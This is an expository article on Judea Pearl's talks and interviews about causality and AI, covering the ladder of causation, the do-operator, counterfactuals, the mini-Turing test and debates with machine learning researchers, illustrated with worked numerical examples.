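# Judea Pearl's interviews and talks on causality and artificial intelligence

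## The 2012 Turing Award lecture and the ladder of causation

Judea Pearl is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who helped bring probability into artificial intelligence. Since the 1990s he has worked mainly on how to express causal knowledge mathematically and how a machine could reason with it. In lectures and interviews over more than a decade, he has argued that machines will not reach human-level intelligence without a model of cause and effect. His argument rests on a fairly small body of theory, most of which was in place by the time he won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

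Pearl studied at the Technion in Israel and joined UCLA in 1970. In the early 1980s he thought that AI mainly lacked a way to handle uncertainty. His answer was the Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable is a dot, with arrows running into it from the variables it directly depends on. Each variable also has a small table that gives its probabilities for each combination of those variables' values. A full table of probabilities for thirty yes/no variables has over a billion entries, but if each variable depends directly on at most three others, a network needs no more than 240 numbers. A program can then quickly work out how likely one fact is, given some others.

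The networks caught on at once, but Pearl came to think that they left out something essential. In *The Book of Why*, a popular book written with the mathematician Dana Mackenzie, he calls it a mistake to have treated causality as mere shorthand for probabilistic dependence (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018). The book gives a case with three variables. In a chain, A affects B and B affects C. In a fork, B affects both A and C, as air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings rain. In both arrangements A and C vary together, and the connection disappears once we know B, so the arrangements cannot be distinguished by any amount of data on the three variables. But changing A directly will change C in the chain and not in the fork, just as pushing the barometer's needle does not bring rain. A Bayesian network, read only as a store of probabilities, cannot express this difference.

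### The lecture in Toronto

Pearl gave his award lecture, "The Mechanization of Causal Inference: A 'Mini Turing Test' and Beyond", on 24 July 2012 in Toronto, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In his abstract, which AAAI (2012) published with the programme, he equates mechanizing counterfactual reasoning with passing a small Turing test "in causal conversations". He also promises lessons about what "big data" can and cannot do for the sciences. A transcript of the lecture follows a short biography at the start of *Probabilistic and Causal Inference* (2022), a volume of Pearl's works edited by Hector Geffner, Rina Dechter and Joseph Halpern.

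Douglas Fisher, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, summarized the talk a few days later for the CCC Blog (2012). Fisher wrote that Pearl began with the human "obsession" with ascribing causes, cited Democritus and Hume, and then turned to Genesis. When God proposes to destroy Sodom, Abraham asks what would happen if the city held fifty righteous people, and then tries smaller numbers. Pearl called him "the first scientist". *Audio interview with Judea Pearl*, recorded the same year, makes the reason clearer. Abraham could hardly have doubted that God can count, so he must have been looking for a general rule for how many righteous people it takes to save any city. He looked for it by varying a number in his imagination, roughly as a scientist would test a hypothesis.

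Pearl then traced the history of the causal calculus and acknowledged a debt to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in the 1940s had asked what an equation in an economic model means. Suppose a model has consumption equal to 0.8 times income. Algebra lets us rewrite this as income equals consumption divided by 0.8, but it doesn't follow that people can raise their incomes by spending more. Haavelmo read the equation as describing an experiment in which we set income to some level and consumption responds. Pearl adopted this reading, in which the right side of an equation determines the left.

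Pearl then went through his models in the order he had developed them, for probabilities, then causes, then counterfactuals, with examples that included medicine. Fisher also records his remark that AI researchers in particular had to settle such matters because "we don't have the luxury of philosophizing" if the aim is to build intelligent systems.

Pearl closed the lecture with the transfer of findings from one population to another, a problem he was then working on with his student Elias Bareinboim. In *Judea Pearl on the future of causality and computer intelligence*, an interview published five days before the lecture, Pearl (2012) complained that the usual way of pooling studies amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to estimate properties of bananas". In a hypothetical example of what he wanted instead, a trial finds that a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among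 the young and by 5 among the old. In the trial city 80 percent of patients are young, so the average gain is 17 points. In a second city 40 percent are young, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5, or 11 points. This reweighting is correct only if age is the one relevant difference between the cities, a causal assumption that the trial data cannot test. Pearl's calculus lets a researcher state that assumption and derive which adjustment, if any, follows from it.

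### Three levels of question

The lecture moves from probabilities to causes to counterfactuals, a sequence Pearl later named the ladder of causation. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) had already ordered causal questions into these three levels, each requiring more detailed information than the one below.

Association, the lowest level, concerns how seeing one thing changes what we believe about another. A shop manager who wants to know what share of toothpaste buyers also buy floss can find out by counting receipts. The answer is a conditional probability, P(floss | toothpaste), whether or not either purchase causes the other.

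Intervention concerns what happens if we act. Suppose the manager wants to know how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect floss sales. Sales records from weeks when the price was high may mislead her, because the price may have been high during a general shortage, when every other shop had raised its price too. If she alone doubles it, customers can buy their toothpaste elsewhere. Pearl writes the quantity she needs as P(floss | do(price doubled)), using "do" to distinguish it from the probability of floss sales in weeks when the price happened to be double.

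The do-operator has an exact meaning in a causal model, where each variable has its own mechanism that determines it from its causes. Pearl computes the effect of do(X = x) by deleting every arrow into X, fixing X at x, and recomputing everything else with the remaining mechanisms unchanged. He calls this surgery. The arrows are deleted because setting X by hand overrides whatever would normally determine it.

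Counterfactuals are the top level. For example, someone whose headache has gone after taking aspirin might ask whether it would have gone without the pill. No experiment can withhold the pill from a person who has already swallowed it. Pearl answers such questions in three steps. He uses what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background conditions, performs the surgery for the imagined change, and then computes the outcome in the altered model, keeping the updated background. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he explains that he puts counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer them can also answer the other two kinds of question, but not the reverse.

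### The firing squad, with numbers

*The Book of Why* illustrates all this with an execution. A court gives an order, a captain passes it on, two riflemen obey, and either shot is enough to kill. The version in the book has no uncertainty in it. With two probabilities added (and the captain left out, since he only relays the order), the three levels give three different numbers:

- The court orders the execution with probability 0.7.
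- Rifleman A fires if there is an order. If there is none, he still fires from nerves with probability 0.1.
- Rifleman B fires if and only if there is an order.
- The prisoner dies if at least one of them fires.

Suppose first that we *see* that A did not fire. A never disobeys an order, so there was no order. Then B did not fire either, and the prisoner is alive:

P(death | A did not fire) = 0

Now suppose that we *stop* A from firing, say by taking away his rifle before anyone has heard from the court. The surgery removes the influence of both the order and the nerves on A, and fixes A at "does not fire". A's silence is now our doing and carries no news about the court. The order still comes with probability 0.7, and if it comes, B shoots:

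P(death | do(A does not fire)) = 0.7

Last, suppose that A did fire and the prisoner is dead. Would he have died without A's shot?

*Update on the facts.* A fires either on an order, with probability 0.7, or from nerves without one, with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, for a total of 0.73. The prisoner dies whenever A fires, so the death adds no information. The probability that there was an order, given what happened, is therefore 0.7/0.73, or about 0.96.

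To alter the model, we cut the influences on A and set him to "does not fire", but keep the new figure of 0.96 for the order.

*Predict.* Without A's shot the prisoner dies only if B fires, and B fires only on an order:

P(he would have died without A's shot | A fired, he died) = 0.7/0.73 ≈ 0.96

The intervention and the counterfactual involve the same surgery on rifleman A, but in the counterfactual his shot is also evidence that an order had come. How much this evidence matters depends on the story. Forney's university course page, *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, describes a similar squad in which the order comes only 20 percent of the time and one rifleman's nerves fail him 40 percent of the time. If that rifleman fired, the probability that an order had come is 0.2/0.52, or about 0.38, so his shot probably did make the difference.

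The example of the two riflemen is simple enough to reason about without a calculus, but the same confusion can arise over policy. Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a million children, 99 percent of them vaccinated against smallpox. One vaccinated child in 100 has a reaction, and one reaction in 100 is fatal, which makes 99 deaths. Of the 10,000 unvaccinated children, one in 50 catches smallpox and a fifth of those die, which makes 40 deaths. The vaccine kills more children than the disease does, and a parent who looks only at the deaths might want it banned. But if nobody had been vaccinated, 20,000 children would have caught smallpox and 4,000 would have died, compared with the 139 who died from either cause. The figure of 4,000 comes from applying the mechanism of the disease to a situation that did not occur, so it does not appear in the death records.

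### Are there really three levels?

The strongest support for the ladder is a theorem that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). It shows that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, information from one level leaves questions at higher levels undetermined. Collecting more data of the same kind or using more computing power does not help.

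A hypothetical drug trial shows how this works between the upper two levels. Half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of all patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. Both accounts predict the same results in a trial of any size. The trial therefore cannot show whether a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway, as the first account implies, or was killed by the drug, as the second implies.

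The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the boundary between these two levels is blurred, because an intervention is itself defined counterfactually, by what would happen if we did something. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) offers a reply from logic. Knowing which variables affect which can be enough to compute the effect of an intervention from observational data, at least when every common cause is recorded. A counterfactual about what would have happened, given what did, typically also requires knowing the form of the causal laws. So Maudlin seems right that both levels involve "what if" questions, but they still differ in what one has to know, which is the difference Pearl's ranking is about.

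The drug trial also raises an objection to Pearl. If no experiment could ever distinguish the two accounts, there may be no fact about what would have happened to that patient. The statistician Philip Dawid has doubted on similar grounds that statements at the third level belong in science. Pearl and Mackenzie answer with Hooke's law, which physicists use to state how far a particular spring would have stretched under a different weight. This answer is good where many experiments have established the mechanism, but weaker for a new drug that nobody understands, where researchers may be able to give only a wide range as the counterfactual answer.

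Others have doubts about the do-operator itself. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), agrees with Pearl and Mackenzie that qualitative causal models and quantitative statistics have separate jobs, but does not think the operator makes sense "as a general construct". For example, people can lose ten kilos through exercise, surgery or illness, with very different effects on their health, so it is unclear what do(weight = 70 kg) refers to. Pearl is dismissive of this line of thought. In the July 2012 interview he gave his mantra as "Think Nature, not experiment", and said that Newton could not have tied the tides to the moon if he had worried about how to manipulate it. This seems right for the moon, but a modeller probably has to split body weight into several variables before the calculation means anything. Researchers still use the scheme despite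 such disputes, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) takes the three levels and the do-operator as its starting point.

### The mini-Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. The smaller test in Pearl's title checks whether a machine, given a simple story in any convenient encoding, can correctly answer causal questions that a person could answer. The machine does not need to see, understand English, or discover the story itself.

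Pearl and Mackenzie argue that a machine could not cheat by storing every question with its answer, because the list would be too long. They estimate that only ten yes/no variables would produce roughly 30 million possible questions. A simple count gives a similar figure. If each question asks about one variable, each of the other nine can be left out, seen as 0, seen as 1, set to 0 or set to 1. That makes 10 × 5⁹, or about 20 million questions, before any counterfactuals. With twenty variables, the same count gives nearly 400 trillion. Children handle stories of this size easily, so they must be using something more compact than a list, along with a procedure for extracting answers from it.

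Pearl and Mackenzie present this as a reply to the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument holds that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding them. It does not quite answer Searle, because the man in his room follows a rulebook, and a rulebook can be short. The count rules out the list and shows that some compact representation is necessary, but it does not show that the representation has to be a causal diagram. For that, they rely on a separate claim that no other kind of model was known to pass the test. This claim was reasonable in 2018, but new systems could overturn it.

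A causal diagram does pass. Merrouche and Wuillemin, in *MiniTuring (p46)*, run the book's firing squad as a short program, with even odds of a court order. Given that A fired, the program calculates that B almost certainly fired too. When the program makes A fire, the probability that B fired stays at one half. But Merrouche and Wuillemin built into the program who obeys whom. A reporter who attended every execution in the book's version would record only days when everybody acts and the prisoner dies, and days when nobody acts and he lives. The reporter could not learn from those records what would happen if A refused to shoot.

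By design, the test does not cover how a machine might obtain the diagram for itself. Pearl thought researchers should first find a good way to represent causal knowledge, since a robot without one has nowhere to store what it learns. But he did not think it was hopeless for a machine to learn the diagram. In the July 2012 interview, he noted that programs already competed every year to recover causes from passive observations, and said it would be exciting if one could discover that the rooster's crow does not make the sun rise.

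## The 2018 Quanta and Atlantic interview: deep learning as curve fitting

Pearl took his case to a much wider public in May 2018. By then deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large collections of examples, dominated AI research. The journalist Kevin Hartnett interviewed Pearl at a conference in San Diego and again by phone, and Quanta Magazine published the edited conversation on 15 May as *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. The Atlantic reprinted the interview four days later as *How a Pioneer of Machine Learning Became One of Its Sharpest Critics* (Hartnett, 2018). *The Book of Why* came out at the same time, and Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) made the same case that week in an essay for the Wall Street Journal.

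### From the barometer to the curve

Pearl began with the symmetry of algebraic equations. If we can learn about Y from X, we can also learn about X from Y. As with Haavelmo's equation for income and consumption, the algebra does not show that the coming storm moves the barometer and not the other way around. Pearl meant that scientists' mathematics gave them no way to write causes down, not that they had no interest in causes. He joked that his mother would have slapped him for saying such a thing about science. His do-operator was meant to supply the missing notation.

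Pearl then said that machine learning worked entirely in "diagnostic mode". A program labels a picture "cat" or "tiger", or predicts how something will develop if nobody interferes. His own Bayesian networks had done a similar job in the 1980s, when they made it practical to infer malaria from a fever and a recent trip to Africa. He thought deep learning did the same kind of task far better.

Curve fitting, in its simplest form, means drawing the line that passes closest to a set of points on a graph, then using the line to predict new points. A deep network does this with a much more flexible curve, and Pearl granted that the exercise was "complex and nontrivial". But he held that no such curve could answer a question about intervention, such as what would happen if we banned cigarettes. He said it was "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations are not enough to answer such questions.

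Hartnett then suggested that Pearl didn't sound very impressed with machine learning. In a reply that the headlines left out, Pearl said he was "very impressed", because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. But he complained that researchers had no plan for the problems it couldn't solve.

### Is it a mathematical fact?

Two lights, X and Y, are enough to test the claim. Each is on (1) half the time and off (0) the other half, and the two always match. A complete record therefore has only two kinds of entry, both on and both off, in equal numbers.

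One possible explanation is that a coin toss sets X, and Y is wired to copy it. Another is that the coin sets Y, and X copies Y. Now suppose someone switches X on by hand:

If X causes Y: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1

If Y causes X: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2

In the second case, setting X by hand overrides the wire that runs into it, and Y keeps following its coin. The same happens if a hidden switch controls both lights. Yet the records are identical in all three cases, so more entries would not distinguish them. A program could predict Y from X without error and still have no basis for saying what the switch does. Knowing which event came first doesn't help either, since a rooster crows before every sunrise without causing it.

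Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the confusion would lead to deaths. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. All of them survive if they take a certain drug, and 70 percent survive without it. The drug kills all the other patients, 30 percent of whom would survive untreated. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this example only resistant patients have that symptom. In the records, 74 percent of treated patients survive and only 32 percent of untreated ones. A program trained on those records would predict quite well who lives, and its figures would seem to support treating everybody. But only 25 percent of patients would survive if everybody were treated, compared with 40 percent if nobody were.

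According to the causal hierarchy theorem, data from one level of the ladder almost never settle every question at the level above. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception. The exceptions all concern counterfactuals. If light Y simply copies light X, for instance, observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual about the two lights. Observations alone never settle every question about interventions, because for any model whose variables depend on each other, one can construct a second model in which a single hidden cause produces exactly the same records and no recorded variable affects any other.

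Pearl was right about the mathematics. A learner that has only observational data, and makes no assumptions about how the data were generated, cannot generally work out the effects of actions.

### Adding assumptions

Bareinboim and colleagues note that their theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. Much of their field consists of adding assumptions to passive data, and Pearl had described how this works in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the technical paper he wrote for a keynote in early 2018. He imagines an "inference engine" that takes in a question, a causal diagram and some data. From the question and the diagram it derives a formula for the answer, or reports that no formula exists. Only then does it turn to the data to fill in the numbers. If a recorded variable Z is the only thing that influences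 both X and Y, the formula is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z

The same formula works for the drug, with blood pressure as Z. As with the young and old patients in the two cities, we weight each group's survival rate under treatment by its share of the population. About 24 percent of the population has the symptom, and all of them survive with the drug. About 1.6 percent of the rest do. The result is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 25 percent. We can now get the correct answer from the same records that were misleading before, because we have added the assumption that doctors' choices are connected with patients' chances only through blood pressure.

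Pearl writes that deep learning "excels" at estimating the probabilities in such a formula. He also points out that no pattern in the data could confirm or refute the assumptions in a diagram like this one, so the answer is only as reliable as the person's knowledge of how doctors prescribe.

Sometimes a much weaker assumption is enough. Suppose that rain and the use of a sprinkler are unrelated, but both go with wet grass. If wet grass caused either of them, rain and sprinkler use would vary together. A program can rule out that possibility from records alone if it assumes that no two influences cancel exactly. Pearl lists this kind of causal discovery as the last of the seven achievements in the paper. It doesn't help with the two lights, since two variables that always agree show no such pattern.

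Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that causal inference doesn't require Pearl's notation, because ordinary probability is sufficient if one writes down the probability of everything. In their example, a survey finds that people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so long headaches go with high doses even if aspirin does nothing. To find the effect of a dose, they put two worlds in a single probability model, the surveyed one and one in which somebody assigns the doses. They assume that headaches respond to aspirin in the same way in both worlds, and that the dose depends on the pain only in the first. Standard probability calculations then give the effect without the do-operator. They think much of the dispute comes from using "statistical" to mean only "about correlations among the observed variables".

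This seems right, but it takes little away from Pearl's main point. The assumption that aspirin works the same way in both worlds is causal in any notation, and it did not come from the survey. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), written by researchers outside Pearl's group, likewise defines its subject as requiring assumptions beyond those of associational analysis.

### The reply from machine learning

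A better objection from machine learning researchers was that Pearl had described only part of their field. In *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018), a blog post prompted by the interview, Ferenc Huszár called Pearl's dismissal an overstatement that "conveniently ignores" reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, sees what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A program that learns a board game by playing it sees the results of its own moves, which are interventions. With the two lights, such a program would flip X a few times and watch Y. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the second level, so Pearl's remark that *all* current machine learning was diagnostic was wrong by the standards of his own school.

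Huszár was otherwise persuaded. He wrote that the interview had led him to revisit the do-calculus and that he had become "a full-on believer". He also wrote that it was impossible to tell from data alone which of several rival causal diagrams was correct. He advised his colleagues to treat causal inference as a large and neglected use for deep learning, not as a competitor to it.

Pearl had a partial answer to the objection about acting. *Theoretical Impediments* accepts that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn them by trying out the actions available to them. But it says no existing machine could answer questions about interventions "not encountered before", and its example is again a ban on cigarettes. A government cannot ban cigarettes a million times to see what happens, the way a program can play a million games. The program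 could practise in a simulated country, but then somebody has to build into the simulator how smokers and shops respond to a ban, and that is a causal model. This is a good answer for one-off policies, but it is less convincing where a learner has tried thousands of related actions and has to predict the result of a slightly new one. The theorem does not settle how well a network can do that, so it has to be tested by experiment.

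Pearl had also heard the more technical objection that curve fitting maximizes the fit to the data, while deep learning researchers put much of their effort into avoiding overfitting, in which a network memorizes its examples and fails on new ones. In *NIPS 2017*, a set of answers to questions after a workshop talk, Pearl (2017) replied that this makes no difference. Whatever "acrobatics" the researcher performs, the program still optimizes some property of the observed data and makes "no reference to the world outside the data".

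The label "curve fitting" can mislead, because what a fitted curve predicts depends on where the data came from as well as on the method of learning. A network trained on records of a trial in which a drug was assigned by coin flip fits a curve in the usual way, but this curve predicts the effect of giving the drug, because the patients' condition had no influence on who received it. Text is a harder case, because a medical article may state outright that malaria causes fever, and a program trained on such articles learns from people who have already worked out the causes. The theorem covers records of the variables themselves, such as infections and temperatures, but not written claims about what causes what. Pearl hardly considered this possibility in 2018, though he took it up when Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether ChatGPT had changed his assessment.

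Pearl's wording became more careful within the year. In January he described seven tasks as beyond the reach of "current machine learning systems". In a later version of the paper, Pearl (2018) wrote "associational learning systems" instead. The theorem supports the later claim for systems that have only passive records, but no theorem could establish the earlier one, because it covered everything machine learning researchers were building at the time.

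Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and then chief AI scientist at Facebook, had a different objection. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded the year after the interview, he said Pearl was "right and wrong". He agreed that researchers working with classic neural networks had not worried much about causality, but said many were now working on it, including colleagues at Facebook who were trying to make networks attend to real causal relationships. He thought the main problem with graphs like Pearl's was getting knowledge into them, since relying on experts to write it down does not scale. He also doubted that people are very good at identifying causes, and said small children will often explain that the wind comes from the branches moving.

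### The forecast and the robot scientist

LeCun's doubt about experts applies to the forecast Pearl had given Hartnett. Pearl expected that people would first program conceptual models of reality into machines, in "maybe 10 years", or about 2028. Machines would then propose such models themselves and check and refine them against evidence, much as astronomers had moved from epicycles around the earth to ellipses around the sun. Pearl did not explain in the interview how people could write down a model of anything as large as everyday life, which is the difficulty LeCun had in mind. Machines that propose their own models would avoid this problem, but they would have to be able to get the evidence they need.

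Pearl's own test of progress was whether there could be "a robot scientist that would plan an experiment" and answer open scientific questions. This is a good test, because an experimenter no longer depends on passive records. But for Pearl the important part was already having a model from which to come up with the experiment. In *Theoretical Impediments* he borrows a comparison from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Babylonian astronomers made more accurate predictions about the sky than their Greek rivals, without any picture of what was up there. The Greeks had wild pictures, with tubes full of fire and an earth riding on the backs of turtles. But a Greek, Eratosthenes, thought of measuring the size of the earth, which Pearl says "would never have occurred to a Babylonian curve-fitter".

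From this he concludes in the paper that human-level AI cannot come from "model-blind" learning alone and needs both data and models. This goes further than the theorem, which does not rule out that a network could form its own model if given the right experience. In Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, Pearl described causal reasoning as the foundation for general AI and said that researchers would also have to build social intelligence, humour and "perhaps even fear of death" on top of it.

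## The 2019 Lex Fridman conversation: learning causes, free will and danger

LeCun's worry about how anyone would get enough knowledge into a causal graph is also the main subject of *Judea Pearl*, episode 56 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman was an AI researcher who studied how people behave in partly automated cars. He published the 83-minute conversation on 11 December 2019, but he and Pearl probably recorded it in June, since he mentions that it is Father's Day. Fridman accepted early on that current machine learning mostly estimates conditional probabilities and that Pearl's models do something more, but he kept asking how a machine would acquire such a model.

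### The first graph

Pearl answered that a person supplies the first causal sketch by asking what determines each variable, or in his phrase, who "listens to" whom. The tide, for example, "listens to" the moon and not to the rooster. The machine then combines this sketch with data to work out answers that the person could not have reached unaided.

Pearl's slogan for the order of work was "representation first, discovery second". Even a robot given all the knowledge it could ever need must be able to store it in a form that lets it say whether aspirin or good news on the phone cured a headache. If it can't, learning will not help it. The form must also let a learner replace one cause with another and see which of its plans should change. Pearl gave an example in an interview for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). People used to think that bad air caused malaria, and someone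 who believes this will take a breathing mask to the swamp, while someone who blames mosquitoes will take a net.

This is a sensible argument about the order of research, but it doesn't show that a person has to design the representation, since babies use one that nobody designed.

Fridman also objected that the person drawing the graph may not know enough to draw it. Pearl replied that nobody has to put in more than they know, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. One makes the strong claims by leaving arrows out. In his own research, for example, Fridman wanted to know whether drivers fall asleep more often when the car drives itself, but he could only watch drivers who chose when to turn the automation on. Pearl immediately suggested that they might turn it off when they were very tired.

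So the graph needs arrows from tiredness to automation, from tiredness to falling asleep, and from automation to falling asleep, which is the effect being studied. If Fridman has a record of how tired each driver was, he can adjust for tiredness, as for blood pressure in the drug example. Without that record, he needs further assumptions. If he suspects that dull roads also affect both the use of automation and falling asleep, he has to record how dull the roads were too. Each added arrow makes the graph safer to believe but leaves fewer questions that observation alone can answer. When everything may affect everything else, Pearl said, the researcher needs an experiment or a different kind of observation. He scolded economists for making assumptions they have no reason to believe, just to get an answer.

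This removes part of the difficulty. A person who knows little does not have to draw a false graph, but will be able to answer very few questions with the one they draw.

### Two hundred executions

Fridman then asked whether a machine could at least propose causal models for people to review. Pearl returned to his firing squad example. A robot watches 200 executions and records whether the court gave an order, who shot, and whether the prisoner died. Someone then asks the robot what would have happened if rifleman A had not fired.

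Like the reporter at the book's executions, the robot sees only days when everybody acts and days when nobody does. Its records fit the true explanation, but they fit equally well if B copies A or if B's rifle holds blanks. If A had not fired, the prisoner would still have died under the true explanation but would have survived under the other two.

A machine that only observes can also find a connection where there is no influence. Pearl's example was a pair of coins and a bell that rings when at least one coin lands tails. If the machine records only the tosses on which the bell rings, the second coin is always tails when the first is heads, but only half the time when the first is tails. The coins seem connected only because of which tosses the machine recorded, since neither coin affects the other and nothing affects both.

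When Fridman asked how a machine might do better, Pearl answered "playful manipulation", meaning interfering with things to see what happens. He added that the interference can happen by chance. Suppose A is sick one morning, so only B fires when the order comes, and the prisoner dies. That one record rules out both false stories.

Pearl insisted that the disturbance has to be random. If A reported sick only on mornings when he had heard that a pardon was coming, every prisoner would survive in his absence, and the robot might conclude that A's shot alone determines whether a prisoner dies. To learn from A's illness, the robot has to assume that the illness is unrelated to the court's decision, which is again a causal assumption. A learner that intervenes itself can avoid this assumption by choosing its actions with a coin toss, as in a drug trial. Pearl thought that recovering causes in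 this way was "doable to a certain extent".

### The baby in the crib

Pearl believed that babies learn causes by playing in the crib, where they find out which ball moves which, and from what parents and other children tell them. When Fridman asked how much causal information this takes, Pearl said he didn't know and had not "experimented with the crib".

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her students at Berkeley had experimented with preschoolers. In *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*, Gopnik (2021) recalls that they read Pearl's technical book *Causality* together in 2000. After one meeting, her student Laura Schulz ran to a hardware store so she could build a toy with a switch and two interlocking gears.

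Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, used the toy to test whether children can work out hidden causes. When both gears are in place and someone flips the switch, they start to spin together, whatever drives them. Taking one gear off before flipping the switch tells the possibilities apart:

| How the toy works | Gear A alone | Gear B alone |
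|---|---|---|
| A drives B | spins | still |
| B drives A | still | spins |
| The switch drives each gear separately | spins | spins |
| Each gear needs the other | still | still |

An experimenter showed 54 children, aged about three and a half to five and a half, how each gear behaved alone. Each child then chose from three pictures of how the toy might work, so a guess would be right a third of the time. Between 65 and 86 percent chose correctly, depending on the arrangement. Another 16 children saw the gears but not the switch, so a still gear might only have meant the toy was off. They did no better than chance.

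In a further experiment, 40 children played with the toy on their own or in pairs, and 28 of them tested a gear alone in both positions. The children found it harder to interpret this evidence than to produce it. Of the 18 who ran the test when one gear drove the other, only 7 picked the right picture, and 10 thought that each gear had its own motor. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the children expected two identical yellow gears to play identical roles.

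These results support Pearl's picture of learning by manipulation, at least for small toys that always behave the same way. They also fit his view that representation comes first, because the experimenters gave the children pictures of the possible answers. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues tested how much such hints matter in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022). They let 85 children aged four and five play with a virtual machine that lit up for certain blocks. In some versions one of these blocks was enough, and in others it took two together. Some children had first watched two other machines that made both kinds of rule clear. Of these, 71 percent tried enough combinations to work out which blocks mattered, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen only ambiguous demonstrations.

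The children also tested possibilities that the experimenters had not planned for. About two-thirds tried the same blocks in a different order, and most kept playing for minutes after they first made the machine light up. Kosoy and colleagues conclude that children bring a lot of knowledge about objects and mechanisms to the task. Play alone does not explain where that knowledge comes from.

### Metaphor and the missing millions

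People also have to reason about things they cannot take apart. Pearl said they do this through metaphor, treating an unfamiliar problem as if it were a familiar one. A problem is familiar when we have stored the answers to many questions about it, so we no longer have to derive them. A chess master sees at a glance that a move is dangerous, while a beginner has to work it out, even though both know the same rules.

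Pearl's example was again the Greeks, whose wild pictures of the cosmos he preferred to Babylonian curve fitting. Someone who imagines the earth as a curved shell, like a turtle's, will expect sunlight to strike it at different angles in different places. This idea underlies Eratosthenes' measurement of the earth, which Pearl this time credited to Aristotle. In round modern figures, the sun stands directly overhead in one city and 7.2 degrees from overhead in another, 800 kilometres away. Since 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, the earth must be 50 × 800, or 40,000 kilometres around. The same angles would also fit a flat earth with the sun about 6,300 kilometres above it, so Eratosthenes needed the picture of a curved earth to calculate its size from them.

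Pearl expected robots to arrive at religion by metaphor. A child's first model of authority is a parent, but a robot has only its programmer, so he thought it would explain the origin of everything by something like a programmer. He admitted, though, that nobody had yet written an algorithm that could match unfamiliar problems to familiar ones, as metaphor does.

Pearl therefore had little to offer when Fridman asked about a world of 20 million variables. He said he had been "spoiled by easy problems such as cancer and death", where a researcher can put some twenty variables on a graph. For anything larger, he suggested combining simple models from many disciplines and metaphors, but did not say how. In *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2002) had already separated the problem of how a robot should acquire causal information from that of how it should use what its programmer provides,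 and dealt mainly with the second.

Trying every possible graph quickly becomes impractical, because three variables allow 25 graphs without loops and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Gopnik describes this search as a central problem for theories of how children learn. She sees promise in testing a random sample of graphs, and in choosing experiments that resolve the ambiguities, as children often seem to do in play. Pearl had no method by which a machine could learn a causal model of everyday life.

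### "You should have passed"

Pearl said more about what a machine could do once it had a causal model that included itself. He told Fridman that free will is an illusion, and that AI researchers would explain it by building machines that act as though they have free will. He had already told Quanta Magazine that evolution must have given people the sensation of free will because it is computationally useful.

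Pearl illustrates this with a football coach who tells a player, "You should have passed the ball." The coach doesn't know what the player was thinking and couldn't list all the situations in which a pass would be better. The player has to find whatever led to the decision and give it less weight next time. If the player were a robot that couldn't use such advice, the coach would have to change its software.

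The last chapter of *The Book of Why*, *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, has a more exact version of the idea. A machine can treat its own intention as evidence and ask what would happen if it did something else. Suppose a robot footballer finds the goal crowded half the time and open the other half, with these chances of a goal:

| | If it shoots | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
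| Crowded goal | 10% | 30% |
| Open goal | 50% | 20% |

Suppose also that a badly tuned routine, which the robot can't inspect, gives it an impulse to shoot when the goal is crowded and pass when it is open. If it follows these impulses, it scores 15 percent of the time. Shooting every time would raise this to 30 percent, and passing every time to 25 percent. But if it notices what it is about to do and does the opposite, it scores 40 percent of the time. In Pearl's notation, the average effect of passing is P(goal | do(pass)) = 0.25, but the chance that a pass would lead to a goal, given that the robot was about to shoot, is 0.3.

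The robot can learn this only if it sometimes acts against its own intentions. Pearl and Mackenzie suggest that children do just that when they know what they are supposed to do and playfully do something else.

Pearl proposed testing whether robots play better football once they can talk to each other in this way. If they did, it would show that the language of choice is useful to a machine, but it would not persuade someone who thinks free will requires more. Pearl answered such doubts by saying "faking it is having it", since the abilities in question are very hard to fake. This is convincing for abilities that consist in doing something, because a machine that fakes good chess is playing good chess. It is less convincing for consciousness, where many people think what matters is how things feel from the inside.

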